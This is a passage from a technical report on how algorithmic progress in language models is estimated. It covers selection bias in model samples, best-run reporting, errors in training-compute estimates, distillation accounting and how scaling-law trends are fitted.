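Patel and Han's comparison covers six years. If the 2019 recipe and data had a 2× tuning deficit, the true rate would be 1.40× a year instead of 1.57×. If the 2025 recipe and data had the deficit, the true rate would be 1.76×. Both rates are well outside the published range, and a deficit of only 1.35× would move the rate to the edge of that range.

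### Checking a rerun

- **Settings searched.** For an AdamW baseline, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists the learning rate, warmup, decay schedule, momentum settings, weight decay and which parameters it applies to, gradient clipping (a cap on the size of updates), batch size and numerical precision. A search over the learning rate alone leaves most of these untested.
- **Equal effort.** Both methods should get a similar number of trials, each around its own best values. If the best value is at the edge of the range tried, the search was too narrow.
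- **Scale and data.** Settings from another dataset or a smaller model need a check at the new scale, for the new method as well as the old one.
- **Match with the original.** A rerun that scores well below the published result may have a fault. One that scores well above it probably includes later knowledge, and the author should list which later techniques the old method received.
- **Point of comparison.** Each method should have a run planned to finish at the target. A model that passes the target partway through a longer run could probably have reached it with less compute.
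- **Error bars.** Repeating a run with different random seeds measures noise, not poor tuning. A better interval would also show how far the gain moves under other reasonable settings.

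## Assembling a sample of models and allowing for selection

Rerunning old methods is slow and expensive, so most estimates of algorithmic progress rely on models that other people trained and reported. These models are not a random sample. Some kinds of selection do little harm. For example, dropping the worst tenth of models every year raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. The estimated rate of progress is biased when selection gets stricter or looser over time, or when it differs between large and small models.

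### How a model gets into a dataset

Ho and colleagues (2024) looked for papers that reported perplexity on Penn Treebank or on WikiText-2 or WikiText-103, which are collections of Wikipedia text. Including 25 models they tested themselves, they found over 400 models. They could use only those with a known perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and dataset size, which left about 231.

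The study's model counts don't quite agree. One appendix gives about 370 models with all the necessary information. A limit of three models per paper removed about 50 models according to the main text, but 35 according to another appendix. Both numbers are too small to account for the drop from about 370 to 231, so the study's other exclusion rules probably removed the rest.

Those rules excluded models that used distillation, pruning, automated architecture search or retrieval from a store of text, because such models probably scale differently from the others. Leaving out distilled models probably lowers the measured rate of catch-up progress. The limit of three models per paper prevents one paper from supplying many similar models (one had supplied 14). This limit seems to matter little, because when Ho and colleagues kept every model and estimated how strongly results from the same paper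 resemble each other, the halving time was 8.1 months instead of 8.4.

Requiring a score on a particular text also affects the comparison. Many early models were trained only on the benchmark's own training text, while later ones were trained on web text, sometimes without Wikipedia. In one experiment with a copy of GPT-3, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data lowered WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this one change looks like nearly four years of progress. Models such as GPT-2, whose developers left out Wikipedia, therefore score worse than their algorithms warrant. This makes progress look too slow up to their release and too fast afterwards, although Ho and colleagues think it affects only a few models in their sample.

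Other researchers, including Scher, start from Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI labels a model "notable" if it has over 5,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train (or over 1% of the most expensive model's cost, if that is higher), has over a million monthly users, was the best at some recognised task or has historical importance. Staff can also add models at their discretion. An earlier version of the rules, in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, set the citation threshold at only 1,000 but required an entry in every mandatory field. Analysts who downloaded the notable models in different years may therefore have different samples of the same period.

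When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute. The smaller versions often reach an old capability with the least compute, so leaving them out can make catch-up look slower. Excluding them also discards useful evidence about k, the capability gained per unit of log compute, because models of different sizes trained with the same recipe differ in little except scale.

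### Missing data and forgotten models

Of the 3,731 models in the database, Epoch AI has parameter counts for 64% and training compute for 38%. In June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards but only 131 from 2010 to 2018. With so few early models, a single unusual one can tilt the trend line.

The early models are also unlikely to be typical of their time. People remember and document the models that turned out to matter, while a recent sample includes many that will be forgotten. This survivorship bias makes old methods look better than they usually were, so progress looks slower than it was.

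Dropping models with missing data can change the result a lot. Ho and colleagues' main analysis counts each model's training data once, even if the model was trained on it several times. As a check, they counted every pass, but they didn't know the number of passes for about 90 models. Dropping these models gave a halving time of 3.5 months, or about 11× a year, while assuming a single pass for each gave 9.1 months, or 2.5× a year.

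The 95% intervals overlap widely (1.4 to 20.9 months and 4.8 to 16.9 months), and Ho and colleagues consider the results broadly consistent. However, the second result is close to the main estimate partly by construction, because for those 90 models a single pass gives the same number as the main analysis. The check therefore does not show that the missing numbers have no effect on the estimate.

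### When only records are published

Suppose six teams each train one model a year. In the first year, three teams use 1 unit of compute and three use 4. In each group of three, one team's algorithms are half as efficient as is typical that year, another's are typical and the third's are twice as efficient as is typical. In the second year, every team uses four times as much compute and has algorithms that are twice as efficient, so the true gain in algorithmic efficiency is 2× a year. Journals publish only models that beat the previous year's best.

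| Compute in year 1 | Efficiency compared with typical | Effective compute in year 1 (record to beat: 1) | Effective compute in year 2 (record to beat: 8) | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half | 0.5 | 4 | No |
| 1 | Typical | 1 | 8 | No |
| 1 | Double | 2 | 16 | Yes |
| 4 | Half | 2 | 16 | Yes |
| 4 | Typical | 4 | 32 | Yes |
| 4 | Double | 8 | 64 | Yes |

All the large models pass, but only the most efficient small one does. In the first year's published results, the small model has an effective compute of 2 and the large models have a geometric mean of 4. Four times the compute therefore seems to yield only twice the effective compute, and a regression estimates k at half its true value.

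In this example, compute doubles twice a year and algorithmic progress adds a third doubling of effective compute. With k halved, the growth in compute seems to explain only one of the three doublings, which leaves two for algorithms. Matching each of those two also seems to take two doublings of compute, so the regression estimates algorithmic progress at four doublings a year, or 16× instead of 2×.

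Real filters are less strict, but they can cause the same kind of error whenever a model needs either a lot of compute or unusually good algorithms to be included. Epoch AI's notability rules partly work this way, since a model can qualify by being expensive or by being the best at something.

The threshold method doesn't use k, but luck can bias its estimates. Suppose methods never improve, and each year one team tries to reach a fixed score and needs 50, 100 or 200 units of compute with equal probability. The lowest figure so far falls from 100 to 63 on average over the first two years, a false gain of 1.26× a year. This happens even if every team publishes, because the threshold method counts only record-low figures. Over nine years the false gain shrinks to 1.08× a year, since no team ever needs fewer than 50 units. If methods truly improve by 2× a year, luck raises the measured rate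 over the first two years to only 2.08×. This selection effect therefore matters most when the period is short and real progress is slow.

There is good evidence that researchers mostly publish successes. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) summarises Scheel and colleagues' comparison of psychology papers. Of 152 standard papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 papers that journals had promised to publish whatever the outcome. Some of the difference may be because researchers choose guaranteed publication for riskier ideas.

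*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. Nobody has measured this reporting bias for language models, so these figures are evidence of its direction there but not its size.

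### Reporting the best run

Researchers often train a model several times, with different settings or random starting values, and report the best run. If one run has probability P of scoring at most x, the best of n independent runs has probability Pⁿ of scoring at most x. The expected best score therefore rises with n, even though the method stays the same.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, used this formula to estimate the expected best score for any number of tries. On one task, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored higher than a neural network when each had fewer than 10 tries, but lower when each had more. Matching the published score of one question-answering model took about 55 tries, or 18 days on one chip. But of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference, only 10% reported the number of tries, and only 10% reported the spread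 of scores. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the 2019 estimate tends to be too low and derived an unbiased version.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much scores vary by chance on five tasks. They repeated training 200 times for each source of variation, such as the order of the data or the choice of training examples. The variation was about as large as a typical published improvement. In simulations based on these results, comparing single runs of two methods gave a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements.

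These studies predate training runs that cost many millions of dollars, which developers don't repeat 50 times to pick the best result. Reporting only the best run therefore probably inflates the results of small and old models most. If it inflates old models' results more than new ones', measured progress is too slow. But if it inflates small models' results more than those of large models of the same date, k is too low, and a regression overstates progress. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

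Neither is likely to matter much over a decade. If perplexity falls by 10% per year, a one-off advantage of 2% equals about a fifth of a year of progress.

Developers of large models can still choose between versions that differ only in post-training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers, and found that Meta privately tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Developers could withdraw scores they didn't like. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. By luck alone, the best of 27 equally good variants would on average score about two standard deviations above a typical one. A sample that combined such scores with those of developers who tested only one version would make the developers who tested many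 look too efficient.

### When labs choose how much compute to use

Even a complete list of models would not solve the problem, because developers know something about the quality of their algorithms before they decide how much compute to spend. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains what this does to a regression. Whitfill uses the amount of training data as the example, and the same argument applies to the number of parameters. In a simplified model that ignores parameters and the floor on loss,

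ln L = constant − β ln D − β_year × Y − β × ε

Here L is the loss, D is the size of the dataset and Y is the date. ε measures how much better a lab's algorithms are than is typical at that date. By definition, it averages zero and is uncorrelated with the date. An analyst can't observe ε, so they have to leave it out. The true rate of progress is g = β_year/β, and ĝ is the regression's estimate of it.

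Whitfill's theorem assumes that datasets grew over time, that more data lowers loss, that algorithms improved, and that

Cov(ln D, ε) > −Var(ln D after removing its time trend)

In a large sample, the error then has the opposite sign to the covariance:

sign(ĝ − g) = −sign(Cov(ln D, ε))

If labs with better algorithms use more data than other labs at the same date, the regression attributes some of the effect of algorithms to data and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If they use less data, it overestimates the rate. The last assumption rules out a negative relationship between algorithm quality and data use so strong that more data would appear useless or harmful.

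Whitfill argues that the covariance could be positive or negative. It could be positive because the companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. But a company with better algorithms may need less data to stay ahead. If Anthropic could beat xAI with a modest dataset and cared only about having the leading model, it would have no reason to collect a bigger one. The covariance would then be negative, as in the six-team example above.

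*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides weak evidence that developers of larger models tend to use compute less efficiently. This negative relationship was not statistically significant, and selection could have produced it, since an inefficient small model is less likely to attract attention.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated losses for the dates and dataset sizes in Ho and colleagues' sample. In the simulation, the true rate of progress was 45% a year, and the standard deviation of ε was half the average effect of progress since the starting date. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much labs are assumed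 to differ.

### Testing the claim of a ninefold overstatement

Whitfill also tentatively estimates the actual error. In controlled experiments, where nobody's choice of algorithm can affect the result, β is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. Since the estimated rate of progress is β_year/β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes it about nine times smaller. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two values could differ for many other reasons. Gundlach and colleagues cite this result as a possible reduction of about an order of magnitude.

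The "nine times" applies to the growth of log efficiency, so a halving time of 8.4 months would become more than six years, and the 22,000× gain would shrink to about 3×. That is less than the 7.9× that Gundlach's team measured for the modern Transformer over the LSTM in very small training runs.

The calculation also corrects β but leaves β_year unchanged, although selection distorts both. A result in Whitfill's appendix shows how they are linked. Because the regression includes the date, its errors have no correlation with the date, and by definition neither does ε. The fitted and true equations must therefore agree on how fast loss falls over time. Let d be the yearly growth of ln D, and write k for β (hats mark estimates). Then

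k̂(ĝ + d) = k(g + d)

The derivation is correct because the result is the second of the regression's two defining equations, divided by the variance of the date. Selection changes how the regression splits the improvement between data and algorithms, but not the total improvement.

If selection explained the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37, the true rate would be

g = (0.04/0.37)(ĝ + d) − d ≈ 0.11ĝ − 0.89d

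The true rate is positive only if ĝ is more than about 8 times d. Ho and colleagues' coefficients give ĝ = 0.036/0.040 = 0.9 a year, so a positive rate would require datasets to have grown by less than about 12% a year. They grew much faster. Putting Whitfill's two simulated results into the same equation gives d ≈ 0.95, or growth of about 2.6× a year. The true rate would then be about −0.75, which is not believable because it would mean that developers got less than half as much out of each token each year as they had the year before.

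With these values, progress would be negative if the true k were more than about twice the estimate, so selection cannot explain most of the ninefold gap.

Ho and colleagues have another explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over much of that range, the scaling laws of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams have similar slopes despite very different exponents, so it is hard to tell from the sample whether the exponent is high or low.

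The two values of β also measure different things. The experimental value describes the part of the loss above its floor, while Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has no floor. They doubted that this mattered, because adding a floor barely changed their exponents. But the fitted floor for WikiText-103 was almost exactly zero, so the test could hardly have shown a difference.

A fairer comparison is how much the whole loss falls when compute grows fourfold, with twice the parameters and twice the data. Ho and colleagues' coefficients imply a fall of 3–5%. Hoffmann's formula implies a fall of about 8% from a starting loss of 3, or 6% from 2.5. The gap is therefore roughly twofold, not ninefold. Differences in the test text may explain some of the remaining gap.

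Selection could still matter a lot. With the values above, ĝ is equivalent to 2.5× a year. The true rate is 1.7× if k̂ is 20% too low and 3.6× if it is 20% too high. The claim that progress is nine times slower is almost certainly wrong, but selection bias could be larger than the random error in many published estimates.

### Experiments, instruments and comparisons within a lab

The most reliable way to avoid selection bias is to run an experiment in which the researcher assigns compute to each algorithm, ideally at random. The reruns by Gundlach's team and by Patel and Han largely work this way, since no company's strategy determined the size of their models. However, few researchers can afford such experiments at close to the scale of the leading models.

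Whitfill also suggests looking for an instrument, something that changes how much compute a lab uses without affecting the quality of its algorithms, but doesn't propose a specific one. A late delivery of chips might qualify, but a lab short of chips has a strong reason to look for more efficient algorithms, and if the lab finds them, the delay is not a valid instrument.

The equation k̂(ĝ + d) = k(g + d) suggests an approach that takes less work. Researchers can estimate the total rate of improvement from published models, and k from a controlled comparison such as the one Ho and Denain's team made with the Llama families. This avoids selection between labs, but it assumes that the quality of the sample doesn't change over time, so the total rate will be wrong if publication standards rise.

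Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer on a larger scale. They estimated how scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, depend on compute, release period and developer. They gave each major developer its own constant, which accounts for lasting differences between companies, such as better engineers or private data.

They drew their sample from a public leaderboard of more than 4,000 models but found dataset sizes for only 291. Giving fine-tuned versions the dataset size of their base model brought the sample to 809. Of these, 770 were versions of 211 base models, so the sample contains much less independent information than its size suggests.

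For the full sample, Mertens and colleagues estimate a shared gain of 7.5× between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). That is about 3.5× a year between the midpoints. But their coefficients put the entire gain before the middle period, with none after it, so a yearly average is a poor description. The coefficients also give very different gains for different groups of models:

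| Models in the sample | Number | Effect of 10 times more compute (in log-odds of a correct answer) | Shared gain, first to last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, smaller half by compute | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7× |
| Major developers, larger half by compute | 61 | 0.47 | 51× |

The 2.2× and 1.7× gains are not statistically different from no progress. The 51× gain is so large mainly because the estimated effect of compute, which corresponds to k, is less than half as large in that group as in the smaller half. Because the measured rate depends so heavily on which models the analyst keeps, any estimate of this kind should come with results for several samples.

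Including a constant for each developer also can't remove selection within a company. After allowing for developer, period and compute, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If a company tries several recipes on small models and uses most of its compute on the best one, the analysis will still attribute to compute some of the gains that came from the recipe, and so underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress.

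## Estimating training compute, and what errors in it do to the trend

Even an unbiased sample of models gives the wrong trend if the compute figures are inaccurate. Many developers publish some details of a training run but not the total number of operations, so others have to estimate it. Random errors in these estimates tend to make algorithmic progress look faster than it is, in both the regression method and the threshold method.

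### Two ways to calculate training compute

The first way to estimate training compute is to count operations. For each token, a model makes a forward pass to produce its prediction and a backward pass to calculate how to adjust its parameters. The forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass takes twice as many. Training therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

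The second way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieved. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for Llama 2-70B, on chips with a peak of about 312 trillion operations per second. With 40% utilisation, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 8% less than the first method gives.

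The two methods usually agree fairly well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared them on 23 well-documented models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

An operation count will be wrong if the analyst misunderstands the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the parameters that are active for each token. Using all 30 billion parameters of Qwen3-30B-A3B, instead of the roughly 3 billion active ones, would overstate its compute about tenfold. The formula also omits some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, but this matters little unless the texts are very long. For Llama 3.1-405B, a detailed count is only about 6% higher than the formula's estimate.

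A detailed count can also contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database's methods, counts 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for training the original 2017 Transformer. But the calculation uses an input of 64 numbers per token for each attention head, a part of the model that relates tokens to one another, when the correct size is 1,024. Correcting this raises the total to about 9.3 × 10¹⁸, close to the 9.6 × 10¹⁸ from 6 × N × D.

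The main weakness of the hardware method is uncertainty about utilisation, which Epoch AI's database records for only 63 of its 3,731 models. Utilisation typically lies between 20% and 60% for language models, so an analyst who assumes 40% could overestimate compute by 2× or underestimate it by 1.5×. The analyst also needs to know the number format, because halving the number of bits per number usually doubles a chip's peak speed. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, Epoch AI knew only that training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on V100 chips, so it assumed a 16-bit format and 30% utilisation, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

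When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores and compute of well-documented models, then finds the compute at which the curve matches the model's scores. This assumes that the model is about as efficient as the others, but differences in efficiency are what studies of algorithmic progress measure. Epoch AI says that analyses of benchmarks and compute should exclude these estimates, and its database labels them so that users can filter them out.

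### How uncertain the figures are

Epoch AI grades its confidence in each model's figures, and each grade corresponds to a 90% interval. The third column below converts that interval to one standard deviation, assuming errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Grade | 90% interval | One standard deviation | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3× either way | 2× | The developer reported the details, or only utilisation is a guess |
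| Likely | Within 10× | 4× | The number format is also unknown |
| Speculative | Within 31× | 8× | The length of the run and the hardware are guesses |

MedBERT, a medical language model, is an example of the middle grade. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100, but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits. These missing details could change the estimate of training compute by a factor of 4.

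The grades are rough. Llama 2-70B is graded "Confident", although its two estimates differ by much less than 3×, so many figures with this grade are probably more accurate than the interval suggests. Each grade also describes whichever is most uncertain of compute, parameters and dataset size, usually compute. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades have referred to 90% intervals only since June 2024, so older copies of the data may use them differently.

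Epoch AI's guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, based on second-hand reports. But GPT-4 is the first model on four of the lines in Scher's main analysis, which was meant to include only the two higher grades. The database had presumably given it a higher grade by then. Filtering by grade doesn't replace reading the notes on the models that most affect the result.

### What the totals leave out

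Epoch AI's training compute totals include pre-training and post-training but exclude other uses, such as generating synthetic data, according to its *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. In practice, they often omit post-training too. The database has a separate fine-tuning figure for only 260 models, and Scher treated its totals as mostly pre-training.

Older kinds of post-training hardly affect a model's total training compute. Erben and colleagues calculate that one such step, which taught Tülu 405B to prefer better answers, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Pre-training took about 80,000 times as much. Reasoning training can take far more compute than these older methods. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it took about a fifth as much as pre-training the base model.

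The compute used for reinforcement learning is also easy to underestimate, because the model has to generate its own training data. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it. An analyst who counted only the training step would underestimate the total by a factor of about 540.

Synthetic data from another model raises a similar problem. Generating it for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. That figure excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o, which generated the data. Phi-4 is an extreme case, since few models rely so heavily on synthetic data.

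Whether to count failed runs and discarded experiments is more contentious. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count them because developers often train several versions and keep the best. Erben and colleagues would exclude them, arguing that experiments add more to general knowledge than to one model. For catch-up progress, excluding them makes sense if followers can copy the successful recipe. A follower who has to rediscover it will need more compute than estimated.

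### DistilBERT and its uncounted teacher

The 33× catch-up gain given earlier for DistilBERT leaves out the compute used to train BERT, the "teacher" that DistilBERT, the "student", learned to imitate. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) report in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* that the student scored 77.0 on a set of language tests and the teacher scored 79.5.

The two models came out about a year apart, so the threshold method, with a threshold of 77, would show progress of 33× a year. But DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT as its teacher. If we add BERT's training compute to DistilBERT's own 3%, the total is 103% of BERT's, so distillation did not reduce the compute needed.

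The teacher, BERT, contributed substantially to the student's score. Sanh and colleagues initialized the student with every other layer of BERT. The score fell by 3.7 points when they started from random values instead, and by 3.0 points when they removed the part of the training that matched the student's predictions to BERT's.

A teacher can have many students, so counting all of its training compute toward one of them may be too strict. If that compute is divided equally among ten students, each one's total is 13% of BERT's compute, and the gain is 7.7×. With 100 students, the gain is 25×. The teacher also uses compute while the student trains, because it has to make its own prediction for every example. BERT has 110 million parameters and DistilBERT has 66 million, so these forward passes use more than half as much compute as the student's own training. Chip-hours normally include this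 work if it runs on the same chips, but 6 × N × D for the student does not.

Even the student's 3% is uncertain, because Sanh and colleagues report about 90 hours on eight V100s but not the number format or utilisation. MedBERT's figure has the same kind of ambiguity.

Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on who will use the estimate. Casper and colleagues would exempt models that anyone can download, because new developers get them for free. By the same reasoning, a forecast of catch-up can leave out an open teacher, but it should count the teacher if followers would have to train their own. An estimate of frontier progress should also count the teacher. For legal purposes, the European Commission includes the original model's compute in a distilled model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose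 AI models* (2025). An analyst who combined totals from regulatory filings with Epoch AI's would therefore be mixing two definitions.

### Random error and the regression method

In the regression equation given earlier, let x be the natural logarithm of a model's true training compute. The analyst sees only an estimate, x + η, where η is a random error. To find k, the regression in effect compares models of different sizes after removing the time trend. The errors make the models' compute look more spread out than it really is, but leave their capabilities unchanged. The same differences in capability now seem to require larger differences in compute, so the estimated slope is too flat:

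k̂ = λ × k

λ is the share of the variation in estimated log compute, after removing the time trend, that is real:

λ = Var(x without its trend) / (Var(x without its trend) + Var(η))

*When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for a regression with one explanatory variable. The errors have no time trend, so they don't change how fast capability or estimated compute grows. As with selection bias, the total yearly improvement therefore stays the same:

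k̂ × (ĝ + d) = k × (g + d)

Substituting λ × k for k̂ gives

ĝ + d = (g + d)/λ

The regression attributes too much of the improvement to algorithms rather than compute. Suppose the true algorithmic gain is 3× a year and compute grows 4.1× a year. Then g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and d = ln 4.1 ≈ 1.41, which sum to about 2.51. If λ is 0.9, dividing the sum by λ gives 2.79, and subtracting d leaves 1.38, or an estimated gain of about 4.0× a year. If λ is 0.8, the estimate is about 5.6× a year. Using the 4.4× growth that Epoch AI finds since 2010 would barely change these results.

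*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) explains that this bias remains even with unlimited data. Random errors in the capability scores, by contrast, make the estimated slope noisier but don't bias it.

The derivation assumes that the errors average to zero on a log scale and are unrelated to true compute, date and capability. It also assumes that k and g are the same for every model, and that labs with better algorithms don't systematically use more or less compute than others at the same date. Whitfill questions that last assumption. If it is wrong, that would add a separate bias, which could go in either direction.

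Some errors don't fit this description. If an analyst assumes 40% utilisation for every model, the estimates are less spread out than the true values, and k remains unbiased as long as actual utilisation is unrelated to the rest of the calculation. A misread token count or a rumour about a cluster's size, however, does flatten the slope. The overall bias therefore depends on the sources of the errors as well as their size.

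The comparison of 23 models gives a rough idea of λ. The two methods' estimates had an R² of 0.897, or a correlation of about 0.95. If the R² was calculated on a log scale, and both methods have equally large and unrelated errors, about 95% of the variation in the estimates is real. But that variation includes the time trend, which λ excludes. If the trend accounts for half of the variation in the estimates, λ is about 0.89, and if it accounts for three quarters, λ is about 0.79. Values of 0.8 to 0.9 are therefore plausible even for well-documented models.

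In their 2025 study of capability scores, Ho and colleagues largely avoid this bias because they estimate k within the Llama families, whose parameter and token counts Meta published. Errors in the compute figures for other models add noise to those models' estimated efficiency but do not lower k.

### Random error and the threshold method

The threshold method selects the models with the lowest compute estimates, which are disproportionately the ones whose compute someone has underestimated.

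Suppose that every model reaching some score took the same compute to train, and that errors in the compute estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of two. The lowest estimate is typically about 2.2 times too low among five models and about 4.8 times too low among 50. Growing the pool from 5 to 50 models therefore lowers the lowest estimate by a factor of about 2.1, which looks like a gain in efficiency even though methods haven't improved. This false gain is about 2.1× a year if the growth takes one year, and about 1.5× a year if it takes two. As with lucky training runs, the false gain is smaller when methods really are improving quickly.

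The next table shows how both biases grow with the size of the errors. For the regression, it assumes a true gain of 3× a year and a standard deviation of a factor of ten in true compute at a given date. For the threshold method, it assumes no true gain.

| Grade of every model | λ | Regression estimate (true gain 3×) | False fall as the pool grows from 5 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.92 | 3.7× a year | 2.1× |
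| Likely | 0.73 | 7.6× a year | 4.6× |
| Speculative | 0.55 | 24× a year | 9.7× |

These are probably upper limits for each grade, since many figures are more accurate than their intervals suggest. But a narrower range of compute would make the regression bias worse. If the real spread were a factor of three instead of ten, even "Confident" figures would give a λ of 0.73.

Overestimates have much less effect on the threshold method. A model with an inflated compute estimate drops out, unless it was the first to reach the threshold. In that case, the overestimate makes the trend line too steep.

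A few bad entries can change the estimated trend substantially, as they did in Scher's analysis. Early versions used Epoch AI's figures unchanged and gave about 200× a year. Scher traced this to a couple of models whose compute figures seemed wrong, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Correcting the errors brought the rate down to the published 57×. Scher checked only some of the influential models, and an error too small to look absurd can still put a model on the line.

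Ho and colleagues' study may contain a milder version of this bias. Their main estimate, 6× a year, is based on the most capable models at each date. When they used the models with the highest estimated efficiency instead, they got 9×. Part of the difference could be real, but a model also looks more efficient than it is when its compute is underestimated.

### Errors that change over time

If every total were 20% too low, the trend would be unaffected. The trend changes when the missing share grows. Suppose true compute is u times recorded compute, and ln u rises by m a year. Both methods then estimate

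ĝ = g + m

Suppose post-training compute rises within a year from a tenth of pre-training compute to an equal amount. Total compute then goes from 1.1 to 2 times pre-training compute, so an estimate that counts only pre-training would overstate the year's gain by a factor of about 1.8. A true gain of 3× a year would be measured as about 5.5×.

This is a realistic concern for recent models. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Such growth can't last once reasoning training is a large part of the total, but the bias is greatest during the transition. In a survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found too little public data on post-training compute to fit a trend, so nobody can yet make a reliable correction. Scher believed post-training was under 10% of pre-training compute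 for the vast majority of models in the 2023–2025 sample, with Grok 4 as an exception. If so, the bias in Scher's results is small.

Growing use of distillation and synthetic data has the same effect. If the use of synthetic data rose from none to phi-4's level over two years, leaving out the compute used to generate it would multiply the measured annual gain by about 1.12. Leaving out the compute used by teacher models could have a much larger effect, because a teacher may use many times more compute than its student.

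Utilisation may also be rising. Epoch AI found a slight upward trend, though among only 22 models. If true utilisation rose from 30% to 50% over six years and an analyst assumed 40% throughout, the measured annual gain would be about 9% too high. An analyst who assumes a 16-bit format while developers move to 8-bit numbers will also underestimate the compute of the newer models, by up to half.

### Checking the compute figures

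Each important model's compute is worth calculating both ways, because a gap of more than 2× suggests either a mistake, such as counting inactive parameters, or a stage of training that one method leaves out. In a threshold analysis, the models to check first are those on the lines and any that would join them if their compute estimates were somewhat lower.

An analyst with a reasonable estimate of λ can correct a regression with g = λ(ĝ + d) − d. An analyst can also add more random error to the compute figures, repeat the regression with several sizes of added error, and extrapolate the results back to the case with no error. For models with both an operation count and a hardware-based estimate, the operation count can serve as an instrument for the hardware-based estimate. This removes the bias if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but a wrong assumption about the number of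 training runs could affect both.

A simpler test is to restrict the sample to "Confident" figures, as Scher did in one check. But this can also remove influential models, so a change in the rate doesn't isolate the effect of errors. For the threshold method, an analyst can instead draw equal numbers of models from each period and check whether the rate falls.

The totals should also cover the same stages of training at every date. When post-training or teacher compute is unknown, the analyst can calculate the trend once without it and once with a generous guess.

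## Fitting a trend and reading its confidence interval

After collecting a sample of models and figures for their size and training data, an analyst has to choose an equation, fit it and calculate a confidence interval. The best-documented example is the 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. The preprint and the later conference version both include the fitted coefficients and many alternative analyses, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the statistical methods.

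### From coefficients to a halving time

Ho and colleagues started from Hoffmann's scaling law and let parameters and data become more effective each year. A model with N parameters and D tokens, published t years after a reference date, counts as if it had N × e^(g_N × t) parameters and D × e^(g_D × t) tokens. They left out the floor on loss because they could not estimate it reliably, which gives

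L = A/N^α × e^(−a × t) + B/D^β × e^(−b × t)

Here a = α × g_N and b = β × g_D. The fit produces α, β, a and b, so the growth rates come from ratios. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth of log efficiency:

g = a/α + b/β

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / g

The preprint's coefficients are α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. These give a g of about 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96, which is a halving time of 8.7 months or a gain of 2.6× a year. The published central estimate of 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median of many refits.

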